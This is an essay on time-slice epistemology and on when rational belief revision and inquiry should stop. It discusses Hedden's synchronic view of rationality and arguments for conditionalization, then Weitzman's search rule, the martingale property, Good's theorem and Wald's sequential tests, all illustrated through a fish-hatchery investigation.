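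Sarah Moss defends a closely related position. She holds that what it is rational for a person to think or do at a time depends entirely on their mental states at that time, and that there are no other fundamental facts about rationality. On her view, whether someone is a rational person depends on how rational they are at various moments.

On either version, changing one's mind without new evidence is not in itself irrational. If Daniel's belief in the parasite is faulty on Tuesday, that is because it doesn't fit his evidence on Tuesday, regardless of what he reported on Monday.

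### Personal identity and access to the past

Hedden mainly argues against conditionalization, which requires a person's new credences to be based on her own old ones. To apply it, we have to know who is the same person as whom. Hedden imagines a woman, Pre, stepping into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her, vaporizes her, and builds two exact copies, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. But Hedden thinks that if Lefty learns something on arrival, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence alone. Under conditionalization, her credences must be based on Pre's if she is Pre, but otherwise she can start from any reasonable credences.

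Instead of appealing to personal identity, one could say that a thinker's credences must fit those of anyone with whom she is psychologically continuous. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how the rule could do the same. He also asks why continuity should matter, since it is not usually evidence about the question at hand.

Similar puzzles arise at a single moment, which is a problem for the identity argument. Hedden discusses them in a later paper, *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. One agent who believes both a claim and its negation is irrational, but two agents who hold one of these beliefs each need not be, and sometimes it is unclear whether there is one agent or two. He proposes that there are vastly more agents than we thought, and that our purposes determine which of them to assess. A defender of conditionalization could presumably say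 the same about agents over time.

His other argument starts from internalism, the view that being rational means thinking sensibly given one's perspective on the world. Hedden takes a person's perspective to be her present mental state. If Monday's credences have had no effect on that state, they are outside her perspective and can't change what she ought to believe now.

### Why Fickle Frank is still at fault

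Hedden agrees that Frank is irrational, but gives a different reason. He accepts Uniqueness, the claim that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of opinion rational. Frank's evidence stays the same all day while his opinions change, so for most of the day he must be wrong about what it supports.

Hedden calls the version of this norm for credences Synchronic Conditionalization. Let P be the one rational set of starting credences. Someone whose total evidence is E ought to have a credence of P(H | E) in any claim H. If her evidence is E₁ on Monday and she adds E₂ on Tuesday, her credence in H should be P(H | E₁) and then P(H | E₁ and E₂), the same credences she would have reached by ordinary conditionalization. So if Ruth's starting credences at the hatchery were the rational ones, every column of her table was correct on the evidence she had by then, and nobody needs to consult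 the previous column. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes rules of this kind as part of an error theory on which people believe in diachronic norms because synchronic rules mimic them over time.

Uniqueness is controversial. Gideon Rosen pointed out that juries divide on hard cases and palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, often without anyone being unreasonable. Hedden answers that jurors who hear the same testimony still differ in background knowledge, so they don't share their total evidence, and that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being foolish. He supports Uniqueness by arguing that anyone who denies it must regard her own opinions as arbitrary, since she could have held different ones on the same evidence and been equally rational.

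Even with Uniqueness, Hedden's account faces a difficulty about what counts as evidence. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), points out that if a person's evidence consists of her beliefs, then Frank's evidence changes whenever he changes his mind, and his opinions may fit it all day. If her evidence consists only of what she is experiencing now, it will be too limited to support much of physics. The account needs evidence that is rich enough to justify our opinions and that Frank can't gain or lose just by changing his mind.

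### The betting argument

The best-known argument for conditionalization is that people who plan to violate it can be made to lose money no matter what happens. David Lewis gave this argument in *Why conditionalize?*, a 1972 course handout, and Paul Teller presented it in print with Lewis's permission.

Suppose Ruth's assistant, Nell, has sent a water sample to a laboratory. Let E be the claim that the laboratory will find copper in it, and H the claim that copper is killing the trout. On Monday, Nell's credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in H given E is 0.8. But Nell is cautious, so if the laboratory finds copper on Tuesday, her credence in H will be only 0.6. A bookie who knows this offers her three bets, adapted from Hedden's version of the argument, with amounts in pounds.

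| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, on Monday | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Bet 2, on Monday | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Bet 3, on Tuesday, only if E | −0.40 | +0.60 | no bet |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each bet looks fair to Nell when the bookie offers it. On Monday she values the first at 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.80), which is zero, and the second is an even bet on something she thinks is as likely as not. On Tuesday, with her credence at 0.6, she values the third at 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.40, which is also zero. If the bookie adds a penny each time, she will think each bet is a bargain but still end up at least eight pence down. Without the pennies, her loss is the difference between 0.8 and 0.6, multiplied by her credence in E.

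The bookie has to know on Monday which way Nell will depart from conditionalization, and so could not exploit someone whose credences changed unpredictably. The argument is therefore about policies, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) takes Lewis to be defending the norm that one ought to plan to update by conditioning. Nell has her plan on Monday, so a time-slice theorist could accept that norm. Hedden mentions a norm of this kind as a fallback for those who reject Uniqueness. Under it, being disposed to abandon one's credences without reason would be irrational, but actually abandoning them would not necessarily be.

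David Christensen, in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), questioned whether a sure loss shows irrationality when it comes from bets made at different times. Two people can face the same loss. Suppose the laboratory has found copper, Ruth's credence that copper is killing the fish is 0.8, Daniel's is 0.6, and they share a bank account. A bookie who sells the first bet to Ruth and the third to Daniel takes twenty pence from the account whatever is killing the fish. Nobody would conclude that either of them is irrational, or that sharing an account requires them to agree. Christensen argues that a disagreement between Nell's earlier and later selves is no more irrational than theirs.

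Nell's two selves disagree, and each can blame the other. By her Monday credences, the third bet is the mistake, since it is worth −0.20 once E is true, while by her Tuesday credences the mistake is the first bet, which was worth −0.20. The bets don't determine which self is right. Hedden compares her position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does best by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Each of Nell's selves does best by her own credences if she accepts the bookie's offer, but both would prefer that neither had accepted.

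One might object that Nell cares about her future self, whereas the prisoners don't care about each other. Hedden replies that she loses money because her two selves disagree about the facts, and caring wouldn't resolve that disagreement. But he assumes that a person can disagree with her past or future self without being at fault, and Lewis assumed the opposite. The two sides seem deadlocked on this point.

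The betting argument for conditionalization would also prove too much. A bookie can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who violates Reflection, the principle that someone who is sure she will later have a certain credence ought to have it already. (People who expect to conditionalize satisfy an averaged version of Reflection, known as the martingale property.) But Reflection has obvious exceptions. In one of Hedden's examples, a man going out drinking believes that by midnight he will be confident he can drive home safely, but he shouldn't be confident of it now. As Christensen argued, if the betting argument for Reflection has a false conclusion, that is a reason to doubt the one for conditionalization.

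### The accuracy argument

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) defends conditionalization without appealing to betting losses, so it avoids the objection that losing money is a practical misfortune and not a fault in one's beliefs. Greaves and Wallace treat the choice of an updating rule as a decision made before the evidence arrives, and prove that under certain conditions conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy.

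A common way to score a credence is by its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower scores are better. On Monday, Nell has to decide what credence in H to adopt if the laboratory finds copper. Her credence in H given that report is 0.8, so she expects a planned credence of x to score 0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x². The expected score is 0.16 for a planned credence of 0.8, and 0.20 for either 0.6 or 1, the latter being closer to Daniel's approach.

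The general proof assumes that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. Squared distance meets this condition.

1. Before the evidence arrives, the thinker lists the reports she might receive, exactly one of which will come. A plan assigns new credences to each report.
2. The expected error of a plan is the sum, over the reports, of her credence in that report times the error she expects if it comes.
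3. What the plan prescribes for one report makes no difference to her error under another, so she can minimize each term separately.
4. Within each term, she is using her old credences given that report. By strict propriety, they rate themselves as the most accurate credences to adopt.

So, judged by her Monday credences, the best plan is to conditionalize. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) gives an argument that doesn't rely on her expectations. If someone's plan isn't to conditionalize the credences she has, some other pair of credences and plan would give her less total error however things turned out. Nell starts with 0.40 in "E and H", 0.10 in "E but not H" and 0.50 in "not E". If she had started with 0.34, 0.18 and 0.48 and planned to conditionalize, her total squared error, summed over the three credences and both days, would have been smaller whichever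 of the three possibilities was true.

But having a good plan on Monday isn't the same as changing one's credences rationally on Tuesday. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* makes explicit, the plan's expected accuracy is calculated with the thinker's original credences. Suppose Nell planned to conditionalize, but on Tuesday, after getting the report, finds her credence is 0.6 instead of the planned 0.8. Relative to her new credence, 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24 and 0.8 has one of 0.28. She now expects to be less accurate if she follows her plan, so strict propriety, which favoured the plan on Monday, favours abandoning it on Tuesday.

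*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) tries to close this gap. It defends an argument that its author had proposed with Hannes Leitgeb and later given up. In the revived version, a thinker chooses by her old credences after ruling out the possibilities that the new evidence excludes, and this gives Nell a credence of 0.8. The rule is most persuasive when the report has arrived but her credences haven't yet changed, since Monday's credences are then the only ones she has. It is less persuasive once she has drifted to 0.6. A time-slice theorist will ask why she should defer to an opinion she no longer holds, and it is hard to answer without assuming that her past opinions have authority over her.

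### Forgotten evidence

Under conditionalization, someone who is certain of a claim, with a credence of 1, stays certain of it whatever evidence they get later. William Talbott pointed out in 1991 that this makes no sense for anyone who forgets. Someone eating spaghetti tonight can be certain of it, but in a year he won't remember what he ate, and it would be absurd for him to still be certain.

Frank Arntzenius devised a stranger case in 2003, which Hedden quotes. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as she enters the city. If she goes by the mountains, they leave her memory intact. She knows all this beforehand. Suppose the coin sends her by the mountains. On the road she is rightly certain of where she is. Once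 she is in the city, her credence that she came by the mountains should apparently drop to 0.5, because she would seem to remember them whichever way she came. She has neither learned anything new that bears on her route nor forgotten anything, yet conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1.

The time-slice view handles this case well. Synchronic Conditionalization gives 0.5 directly, because her present evidence doesn't distinguish between the routes. A defender of conditionalization can say that the rule covers only gains in evidence, not losses. Hedden answers that the rule is then an incomplete account of how to change one's mind. Michael Titelbaum has tried to complete the account with a diachronic theory that allows for forgetting, though Hedden thinks his own theory is simpler.

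The accuracy argument doesn't clearly favour either side here. Before the coin toss, the traveller knows that she will later seem to remember mountains whichever way she goes, so she can make only one plan for what to believe then. If she plans to be certain of the mountains, her expected squared error is 0.5. If she plans to have a credence of 0.5, it is 0.25, so at home she would choose the credence that Hedden recommends. On the mountain road, however, she knows which way she came and would prefer to stay certain of it later. Her preferences at these two times conflict, and someone who thinks that past preferences have authority has to say which of the two has it.

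Biased forgetting is a harder case for Hedden's view. Suppose Daniel wants copper to be the cause so much that he forgets every fact against it, including that the first tank was crowded. By Friday the bias has gone, and his remaining evidence strongly favours copper. On Hedden's view, Daniel was irrational while he was biased, but on Friday neither he nor his belief need be irrational. Hedden compares this to a seizure that erased the same facts, which would not make the belief irrational. He calls selective forgetting "epistemically suboptimal", as all forgetting is, but distinguishes it from ignoring evidence one still has, which he counts as irrational.

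He says the same about a bias that keeps someone away from conferences and bookshops where they might find contrary evidence. By the same reasoning, Kornblith's physicist would be irrational while he is disposed not to listen, but his belief in his theory need not be irrational. This position is consistent, but it criticizes the disposition rather than the belief, which is what people most want to criticize.

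### Processes as the thing to judge

The arguments so far concern states, or pairs of states at different times. Some philosophers apply rational requirements to the reasoning that leads from one state to the next.

In a 2007 exchange with John Broome, Niko Kolodny distinguished state requirements, which forbid certain combinations of attitudes, from process requirements, which concern how a person forms and revises attitudes. Suppose Daniel believes that copper is to blame but also judges that his evidence doesn't settle the matter. A state requirement forbids that combination, and he can satisfy it by giving up either attitude. On Kolodny's approach, he is required to reason from the weakness of his evidence to giving up the belief. If he instead raises his opinion of the evidence because he wants to keep the belief, he removes the conflict by wishful thinking.

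Podgorski uses a similar idea against Hedden, who he thinks makes the same mistake as Zeno. Zeno argued that an arrow in flight never moves, because at each instant it only occupies its own space. He wrongly inferred that what doesn't happen at any instant never happens at all. Even if present mental states settle which attitudes are rational at each moment, Podgorski argues, there can be requirements on things that take time, such as reasoning. He compares them to a policeman's order not to move, which nobody can disobey at an instant. Such requirements are compatible with internalism, because whether someone reasons rationally over an interval can depend on her mental states during that interval.

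This exposes a gap between the thesis of Hedden's paper, which covers only the attitudes one ought to have at a time, and his general claim that rationality is synchronic. His book, as James Lenman quotes it in *Reasons without Humans*, states the thesis more strongly: "All requirements of rationality are synchronic." That version excludes requirements on processes, but the arguments from identity and internalism don't establish it by themselves. Moss's second claim, that all the fundamental facts are facts about single moments, needs a separate defence for the same reason.

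Podgorski also gives cases in which he thinks judging moments isn't enough. In one, his friend Minnie makes promises for the pleasure of breaking them, except on the thirteenth of the month, when superstition makes her keep them. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to his party. He starts to form the belief that she will come, but this takes a moment, and just as he finishes, he forgets the date. His remaining evidence suggests that she won't come, so by Hedden's standard that is what he ought to believe at that moment. But to believe it by then, he would have had to ignore excellent evidence while he was still thinking.

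In another case, lightning interrupts a woman halfway through good reasoning. Elsewhere, a second bolt puts another woman's brain into the state the first woman's had reached, and she forms the conclusion. Together the two women pass through every momentary state of a single good reasoner, yet neither has formed a belief in response to the evidence. An account that considers only momentary states cannot explain what is missing. The case also counts against conditionalization as a complete account of good revision, since a person could satisfy it through a lucky series of lightning strikes.

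The Minnie case depends on thinking taking time, a point Podgorski develops in "Rational Delay" (2017). A person always needs some time to respond to a new reason, and until she finishes, her attitudes don't fit her reasons. Norms on states would make even the fastest thinker irrational during that time, whereas under norms on processes she is irrational only if she responds badly or fails to respond.

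Julia Staffel looks at what people think during the lag. She calls an attitude held midway through reasoning a transitional attitude, and one reached on finishing a terminal attitude. Suppose Ruth has forty pages of laboratory results and has read ten, which point to copper. A credence of 0.7 in copper may be quite reasonable as an interim opinion, even if the thirty pages she hasn't read point to something else. It would not be reasonable to put it in her report. So the same credence on the same evidence can be acceptable or not, depending on whether she has finished thinking. Daniel might fairly have leaned towards copper on the first morning, so long as he treated it as an interim opinion.

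Hedden replied to Podgorski in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*. He finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing, but allows that the general challenge might be a reason to accept requirements on processes like reasoning. He thinks such requirements are compatible with his view as long as they derive from more fundamental synchronic requirements. The two sides could then agree on most judgments about how someone reasoned, while disagreeing about what makes those judgments true.

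### Judging an inquiry if the time-slice view is right

Much of the case against Daniel can be made without a diachronic norm. Synchronic Conditionalization requires his credences to fit the evidence he had at the time, so his overconfidence violates it whatever he thought earlier. Hedden applies the rational "ought" to decisions at particular instants, so we can also ask whether Daniel's decision to go home made sense given what he knew and wanted when he made it.

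Some faults in an inquiry show up only over a sequence of choices. An investigator might always choose the test least likely to count against the explanation she favours, with a plausible reason each time. A time-slice theorist can criticize her for a bias she has at each moment and treat the record of her choices as evidence of that bias, much as a doctor uses a temperature chart to diagnose a patient's current illness.

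The view does make a difference when the past has left no trace in the present. If an inquirer lost contrary results through a bias she no longer has, a time-slice theorist can't call her final belief irrational, although a process theorist can point to how she came to hold it. The view also makes a difference if Uniqueness is false. Suppose the evidence at the hatchery permits either a modest belief in copper or a modest belief in the parasite. Daniel may then alternate between them all week and be rational every day. The owner could still refuse to pay him for being no use, because he can't repair a hatchery on advice that changes when the evidence doesn't. But to call Daniel irrational as well, he would need something like conditionalization.

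## Mathematical results on searching, updating and stopping

Conditionalization would determine only how far Daniel should revise his opinions once he has some evidence. The hatchery owner also wants to know whether Daniel looked in the right place and whether he stopped too soon. Economists and statisticians have proved results on both questions, and a further result can be used to detect biased revision from a record of someone's credences. Each result shows which policy is best given particular probabilities, costs and rewards, so anyone who uses these results to criticize an inquirer has to examine her estimates as well as her conduct.

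### Where to look first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She knows what each box costs to open and how probable its possible prizes are, and she learns nothing about one box by opening another. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found. Weitzman's main example is a research department developing rival technologies for making the same product, when the firm will use only the best one.

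He gives each box a number, its reservation price, which later writers also call its reservation value. Suppose Pandora already holds a prize worth z and is considering one last box, which costs c to open and contains an unknown prize X. If she stops, she has z. If she opens the box, she pays c and keeps whichever of X and z is larger. The reservation value is the z at which she has no preference between the two:

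z = −c + E[max(X, z)], or equivalently c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

Here E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The second equation equates the cost of opening the box with the expected improvement on what she holds. If the box contains R with probability p and is otherwise empty, the improvement is R − z with probability p. So c = p(R − z), which gives z = R − c/p. (Weitzman's full version also discounts prizes that take time to arrive.)

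Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. This rule can conflict with the obvious policy of starting with the box worth most on average.

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening | 10 | 5 |
| Prize | 100, with probability 0.5 | 60, with probability 0.9 |
| Expected prize minus cost | 40 | 49 |
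| Reservation value | 100 − 10/0.5 = 80 | 60 − 5/0.9 ≈ 54.4 |

Pandora should start with A, even though B would be the better choice if she could open only one box. If she starts with B and finds 60, it is still worth paying 10 for an even chance of getting 100 instead, which brings her expected total from that point to 70. If B is empty, she opens A, which is worth 40. Starting with B therefore gives −5 + 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 62. If she starts with A, she stops on finding 100 and otherwise opens B, which is worth 49, so starting with A gives −10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 49 = 64.5. She ends up with the same prize in either order, but starting with A saves her the price of B half the time, or 2.5 on average.

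In Weitzman's own, more lopsided example, one technology is cheaper to develop, quicker and less variable than the other, and has a higher expected saving. Developed alone, the first is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. But the second has a one-in-five chance of a very large saving, and the best plan is to develop it first. That plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with the first technology. Only the upper end of a box's range affects its place in the order, because the reason to open it early is the chance of finding something good enough to end the search.

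Weitzman proved his rule by induction on the number of boxes. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) recounts that almost forty years later, Kleinberg and colleagues found a new interpretation of the rule, which yields a short proof.

1. Suppose an investor pays all of Pandora's opening costs. In return, if she keeps a prize worth more than its box's reservation value, he gets the excess.
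2. By the definition of the reservation value, the expected excess in a box equals its cost. The investor therefore breaks even if Pandora keeps every such prize, and loses money on average if she sometimes leaves one behind.
3. Pandora now pays nothing, and can never get more from a box than its reservation value. On average, she can't do better than the highest of these capped prizes.
4. Her earnings and the investor's add up to what she would have earned alone, so no policy can earn more than the average highest capped prize.
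5. Weitzman's rule earns exactly that. Pandora opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value, so when she finds a prize above its cap, it beats everything she could still hope for, and she keeps it.

For boxes A and B, the capped prizes are 80 and about 54.4. The average of the higher one is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 54.4, which is again about 64.5.

In the special case that applies to the hatchery, every box contains the same prize, and the rule is to open next the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Weitzman notes that this is also the best way to look for a hidden object. After the first morning, Ruth's credences were 0.50 in copper, 0.25 in a parasite and 0.17 in low oxygen. Suppose that each of her checks would settle whether its explanation was right, and that checking the logs for low oxygen takes ten minutes, checking gill samples for a parasite takes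 an hour, and testing for copper with two tanks takes eight hours. Low oxygen then has by far the highest probability per minute and copper the lowest, so Ruth was right to start with low oxygen even though it was the least likely of the three causes. If she stops when she finds the cause, her order takes about 340 minutes on average, while starting with copper would take about 505.

Errors in the estimates sometimes don't change the order in which the boxes should be opened. Pandora should open box A before B unless A's chance of containing the 100 is below about 0.22, so she could be badly wrong about that chance and still be right to start with A. But someone who supplies her estimates only after the search can justify almost any order. Checking whether an inquirer followed Weitzman's rule therefore requires the probabilities and costs she would have given beforehand.

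Weitzman says himself that the rule also depends heavily on the assumptions of the problem. It doesn't identify the best boxes to open when Pandora can open only some of them, which is why B was the right choice when she could open only one. If the boxes' contents are related, opening one teaches her about the others, and Weitzman thought the best strategy could then be very complicated. Research is usually like this, since a failed experiment casts doubt on similar ones. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways of learning during the search, but not all. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a box without looking inside. For example, if Pandora finds A empty, she does better to take B unopened, since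 checking it would cost her 5 and she has nothing else to choose. Daniel would be in a similar position if the owner could simply replace the pipe.

### Revision without drift

By the martingale property, someone who plans to conditionalize must expect her credence to stay the same on average. Suppose her credence in a hypothesis H is P(H), and she is about to receive exactly one of the reports E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ. After report Eₖ, her credence will be P(H | Eₖ), which equals P(H and Eₖ)/P(Eₖ). To find the average, she multiplies each of these possible credences by the probability of its report and adds up the results:

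Σ P(Eₖ) × P(H | Eₖ) = Σ P(H and Eₖ) = P(H).

The last step holds because exactly one report will come, so the cases in which H is true divide among the reports without overlap.

At the hatchery, there was a 72% chance of learning that the deaths began by the pipe, and this news raised the credence in copper from 0.40 to 0.50. There was a 28% chance of learning that they had not begun there, which would have lowered the credence to 0.04/0.28, or about 0.14. The average weighted by these chances is 0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.14, which equals the original 0.40, so a likely small rise has to be balanced by an unlikely large fall.

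So if Daniel plans to conditionalize and thinks he will stick to the plan, he can't rationally expect an investigation to make him more confident in copper. He can still expect to become more confident in *some* explanation, because whichever one he finds most probable at the end will usually have risen in probability.

This gives a way to detect biased revision without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose the owner of a chain of hatcheries hires Daniel for a hundred unrelated cases. At the start of each case, Daniel writes down his favourite explanation and his credence in it, and at the end he writes down his new credence in that explanation. His credences average 0.50 at the start and 0.65 at the end. If they had been well calibrated and he had conditionalized, the variance of the change in each case would have been at most 0.25, and the average change over a hundred cases would have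 had a standard error of at most 0.05. The actual average change of 0.15 is three times that, so chance is a poor explanation.

The drift shows that something is wrong, but there are two possible faults. Daniel may give too much weight to evidence for his favourites, or he may weigh evidence correctly but start out with too little confidence in them, if they are right 65% of the time. To tell which, the owner would have to find out what killed some of the fish. The owner also has to include every case, because Daniel's average will drift upwards if Daniel files a final report only when his favourite is doing well.

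Some faults produce no drift. Daniel searches badly if he always chooses tests that are unlikely to count against copper, but his credence will still stay the same on average if he gives their results the little weight they deserve. Changing his mind at random would also produce no drift.

The size of Daniel's changes in credence gives a separate check on random revision. If a credence moves from p to q, and the average of q is p, then the average squared change is E[q²] − p², which equals p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]. The sum of the squared changes over a whole inquiry therefore averages at most the initial value of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. Suppose Daniel's credence in copper goes from 0.8 to 0.2 on Tuesday, back to 0.8 on Wednesday, and down to 0.2 again on Thursday. Each swing adds 0.36 to the sum. This can happen to a good investigator who receives very surprising reports, but if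 it happens to Daniel in most of his cases, he is reacting to evidence more strongly than it warrants.

### Free evidence

Whether to stop depends on the value of more evidence. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never has negative value. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the jockey. The question arises because, if a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out Good's proof and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the logician Janina Hosiasson gave closely related arguments in 1931, and L. J. Savage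 proved it independently in 1954.

Suppose someone has to choose one of several acts, and can first make a free observation with several possible outcomes. For each act j and outcome k, let f(j, k) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k.

1. If she chooses now, she has to take the same act whatever the observation would have shown. The best she can do is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).
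2. If she observes first, she can take the best act for each outcome, which gives Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).
3. For any given outcome, the best act for that outcome is at least as good as the act she would have chosen without looking. The second total is therefore at least as large as the first.

An agent's expected utility is strictly larger if she sees free evidence before choosing, unless a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Evidence has value in this sense only if it might change what she does.

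Good applied the result to evidence that a person already has. Consulting one's own records is also an observation and usually takes almost no effort, so an investigator can never expect to gain by ignoring results already in her notebook.

The proof assumes that she maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes on what she learns. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to people who update on uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a fish in murky water. The proof also assumes that looking costs nothing and doesn't affect how well the acts turn out. This fails if, for example, netting a sick trout for a gill sample may kill it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without the theorem's presuppositions. Even when they hold, the theorem is only about expectations, so an observation may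 still mislead her and leave her worse off.

Kornblith's physicist, who wouldn't listen to his senior colleague, could reply that listening was not free for him because he hates criticism. If so, his refusal is consistent with Good's theorem, but he has to admit that he valued his comfort more than whatever the objection might have taught him.

### When the next test seems useless

Most evidence takes resources to gather, so it matters how far ahead the inquirer looks. Suppose Ruth has narrowed the causes down to copper and a virus, with a credence of 0.50 in each. She has a test that is right 80% of the time, whichever the cause is, and its errors are independent between runs. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0.

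After one test, she follows the result and has a 0.80 chance of being right. A second test doesn't improve that chance. If the two results agree, she keeps her answer, and both are correct 64% of the time. If they disagree, which happens 32% of the time, she is back to even odds and may as well guess. Her chance of being right is 0.64 + 0.32/2, which is still 0.80. With a third test she can follow the majority, which raises her chance to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896.

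Now suppose each test costs 0.02. If Ruth looks only one step ahead, she stops after the first test with a net value of 0.78, because a second would cost 0.02 without making her more likely to be right. But she could plan to test twice and run a third test only if the first two disagree. She would be right as often as if she always ran three tests, because a third result can't overturn two that agree. She would need 2.32 tests on average, so the plan would have a net value of about 0.85 (0.896 − 0.046). The second test is worth running because it shows her whether she needs a third.

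An inquirer who drops a line of investigation because the next step won't change anything may therefore be stopping too early. But sometimes no sequence of further tests is worth running, so to defend going on, she should be able to name one that is.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented a general method for problems of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test. It decides between two hypotheses using the ratio of the probabilities they give to the results so far. Ruth's test is four times as likely to point to copper if copper is the cause as if the virus is, since 0.8/0.2 is 4. Each result for copper therefore multiplies the ratio by 4 and each result for the virus divides it by 4, so the ratio depends only on how many more results one side has than the other.

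Ruth chooses in advance the error rates she will accept, α for reporting copper when the virus is the cause and β for reporting the virus when copper is the cause. In Wald's approximation, she reports copper when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, reports the virus when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another test. If both rates are 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. A lead of two gives a ratio of only 16, while a lead of three gives 64, so she stops when one side is three ahead. Because 64 is well beyond 19, her actual error rate is 1 in 65, or about 1.5%, which is lower than the 5% she allowed for.

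She needs about 4.8 tests on average. If she had fixed the number of tests beforehand and followed the majority, she would have needed eleven to be wrong as rarely. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Using the same cost of 0.02 per test, we can compare Ruth's options.

| Plan | Average number of tests | Chance of being right | Net value |
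|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Test once | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Always test twice | 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Test twice, and again if the results disagree | 2.32 | 0.896 | 0.85 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 2.94 | 0.941 | 0.88 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 4.85 | 0.985 | 0.89 |
| Stop at a lead of four | 6.61 | 0.996 | 0.86 |

A lead of three is best here only because of the cost per test. If each test cost 0.05, Ruth should stop at a lead of two, and if it cost more than 0.30, she shouldn't test at all. Daniel's best defence would be that looking at the oxygen logs cost that much, but he would have to show it.

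The test's efficiency depends on exactly one of two hypotheses being true and on errors being independent. If Ruth's testing kit repeats the same mistake every time it tests the same water, three matching results give her no more evidence than one, and she will report a 1.5% error rate when the real one is 20%. Wald's test also sets no limit on how long a particular inquiry may take, so a run of alternating results could require far more tests than Ruth can afford.

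### Looking at the data repeatedly

Wald designed his test for someone who looks at the data after every observation. A conventional significance test at the 5% level, by contrast, has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none only if the researcher analyses the data once. Suppose a researcher is testing a fish feed that makes no difference to growth, and he analyses his data after every ten pairs of fish, stopping only if the result is significant. Each analysis gives him another chance of a false alarm.

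Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the problem in 1969 for several kinds of data. They wanted to know, among other things, how likely a researcher was to get a significant result somewhere within the first 50 tests, and whether this probability became noticeably high only after a very large number of them. It does so quite early. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives these chances of at least one false alarm for normally distributed data, with each look at the nominal 5% level:

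| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |

Ten looks at separate data would give a false alarm about 40% of the time. The figure here is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones. But it keeps rising with more looks, and a researcher willing to continue indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually.

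The usual remedy is to require a stricter significance level at each look. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note. A researcher who plans ten looks can bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5% by requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each. McPherson also told researchers to state the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol, and clinical trial regulators later endorsed such planned designs.

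### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think that this concern about stopping rules is misplaced. Suppose Ruth runs five tests, and the results are copper, virus, copper, copper, copper. The probability of this sequence is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 if copper is the cause and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 if the virus is, a ratio of 64. She may have planned exactly five tests, or planned to stop at a lead of three, or stopped because it was time for lunch. The ratio is 64 in every case, and starting from even odds, her credence in copper should be 64/65. The stopping rule makes no difference because, given the results, it was just as likely to make her stop there under either hypothesis. (This would fail if her reason for stopping was itself evidence, for instance if a colleague who knew the answer told her not to bother with more tests.)

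Ruth can keep testing until her credence reaches 0.95, but she will probably never get there if copper isn't the cause. To get from 0.50 to 0.95, she needs a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of copper. If the virus is the cause, the martingale property keeps the ratio's expected value at 1 however many tests she runs. A non-negative quantity with an average of 1 has at most a 1 in 19 chance of reaching 19, and for this ratio the limit holds even if she checks it after every test. Ruth's chance is only 1 in 64, because she needs a lead of three. The conventional researcher's probability of eventually getting the result he wants rises to 1, whereas Ruth's never exceeds 1 in 64.

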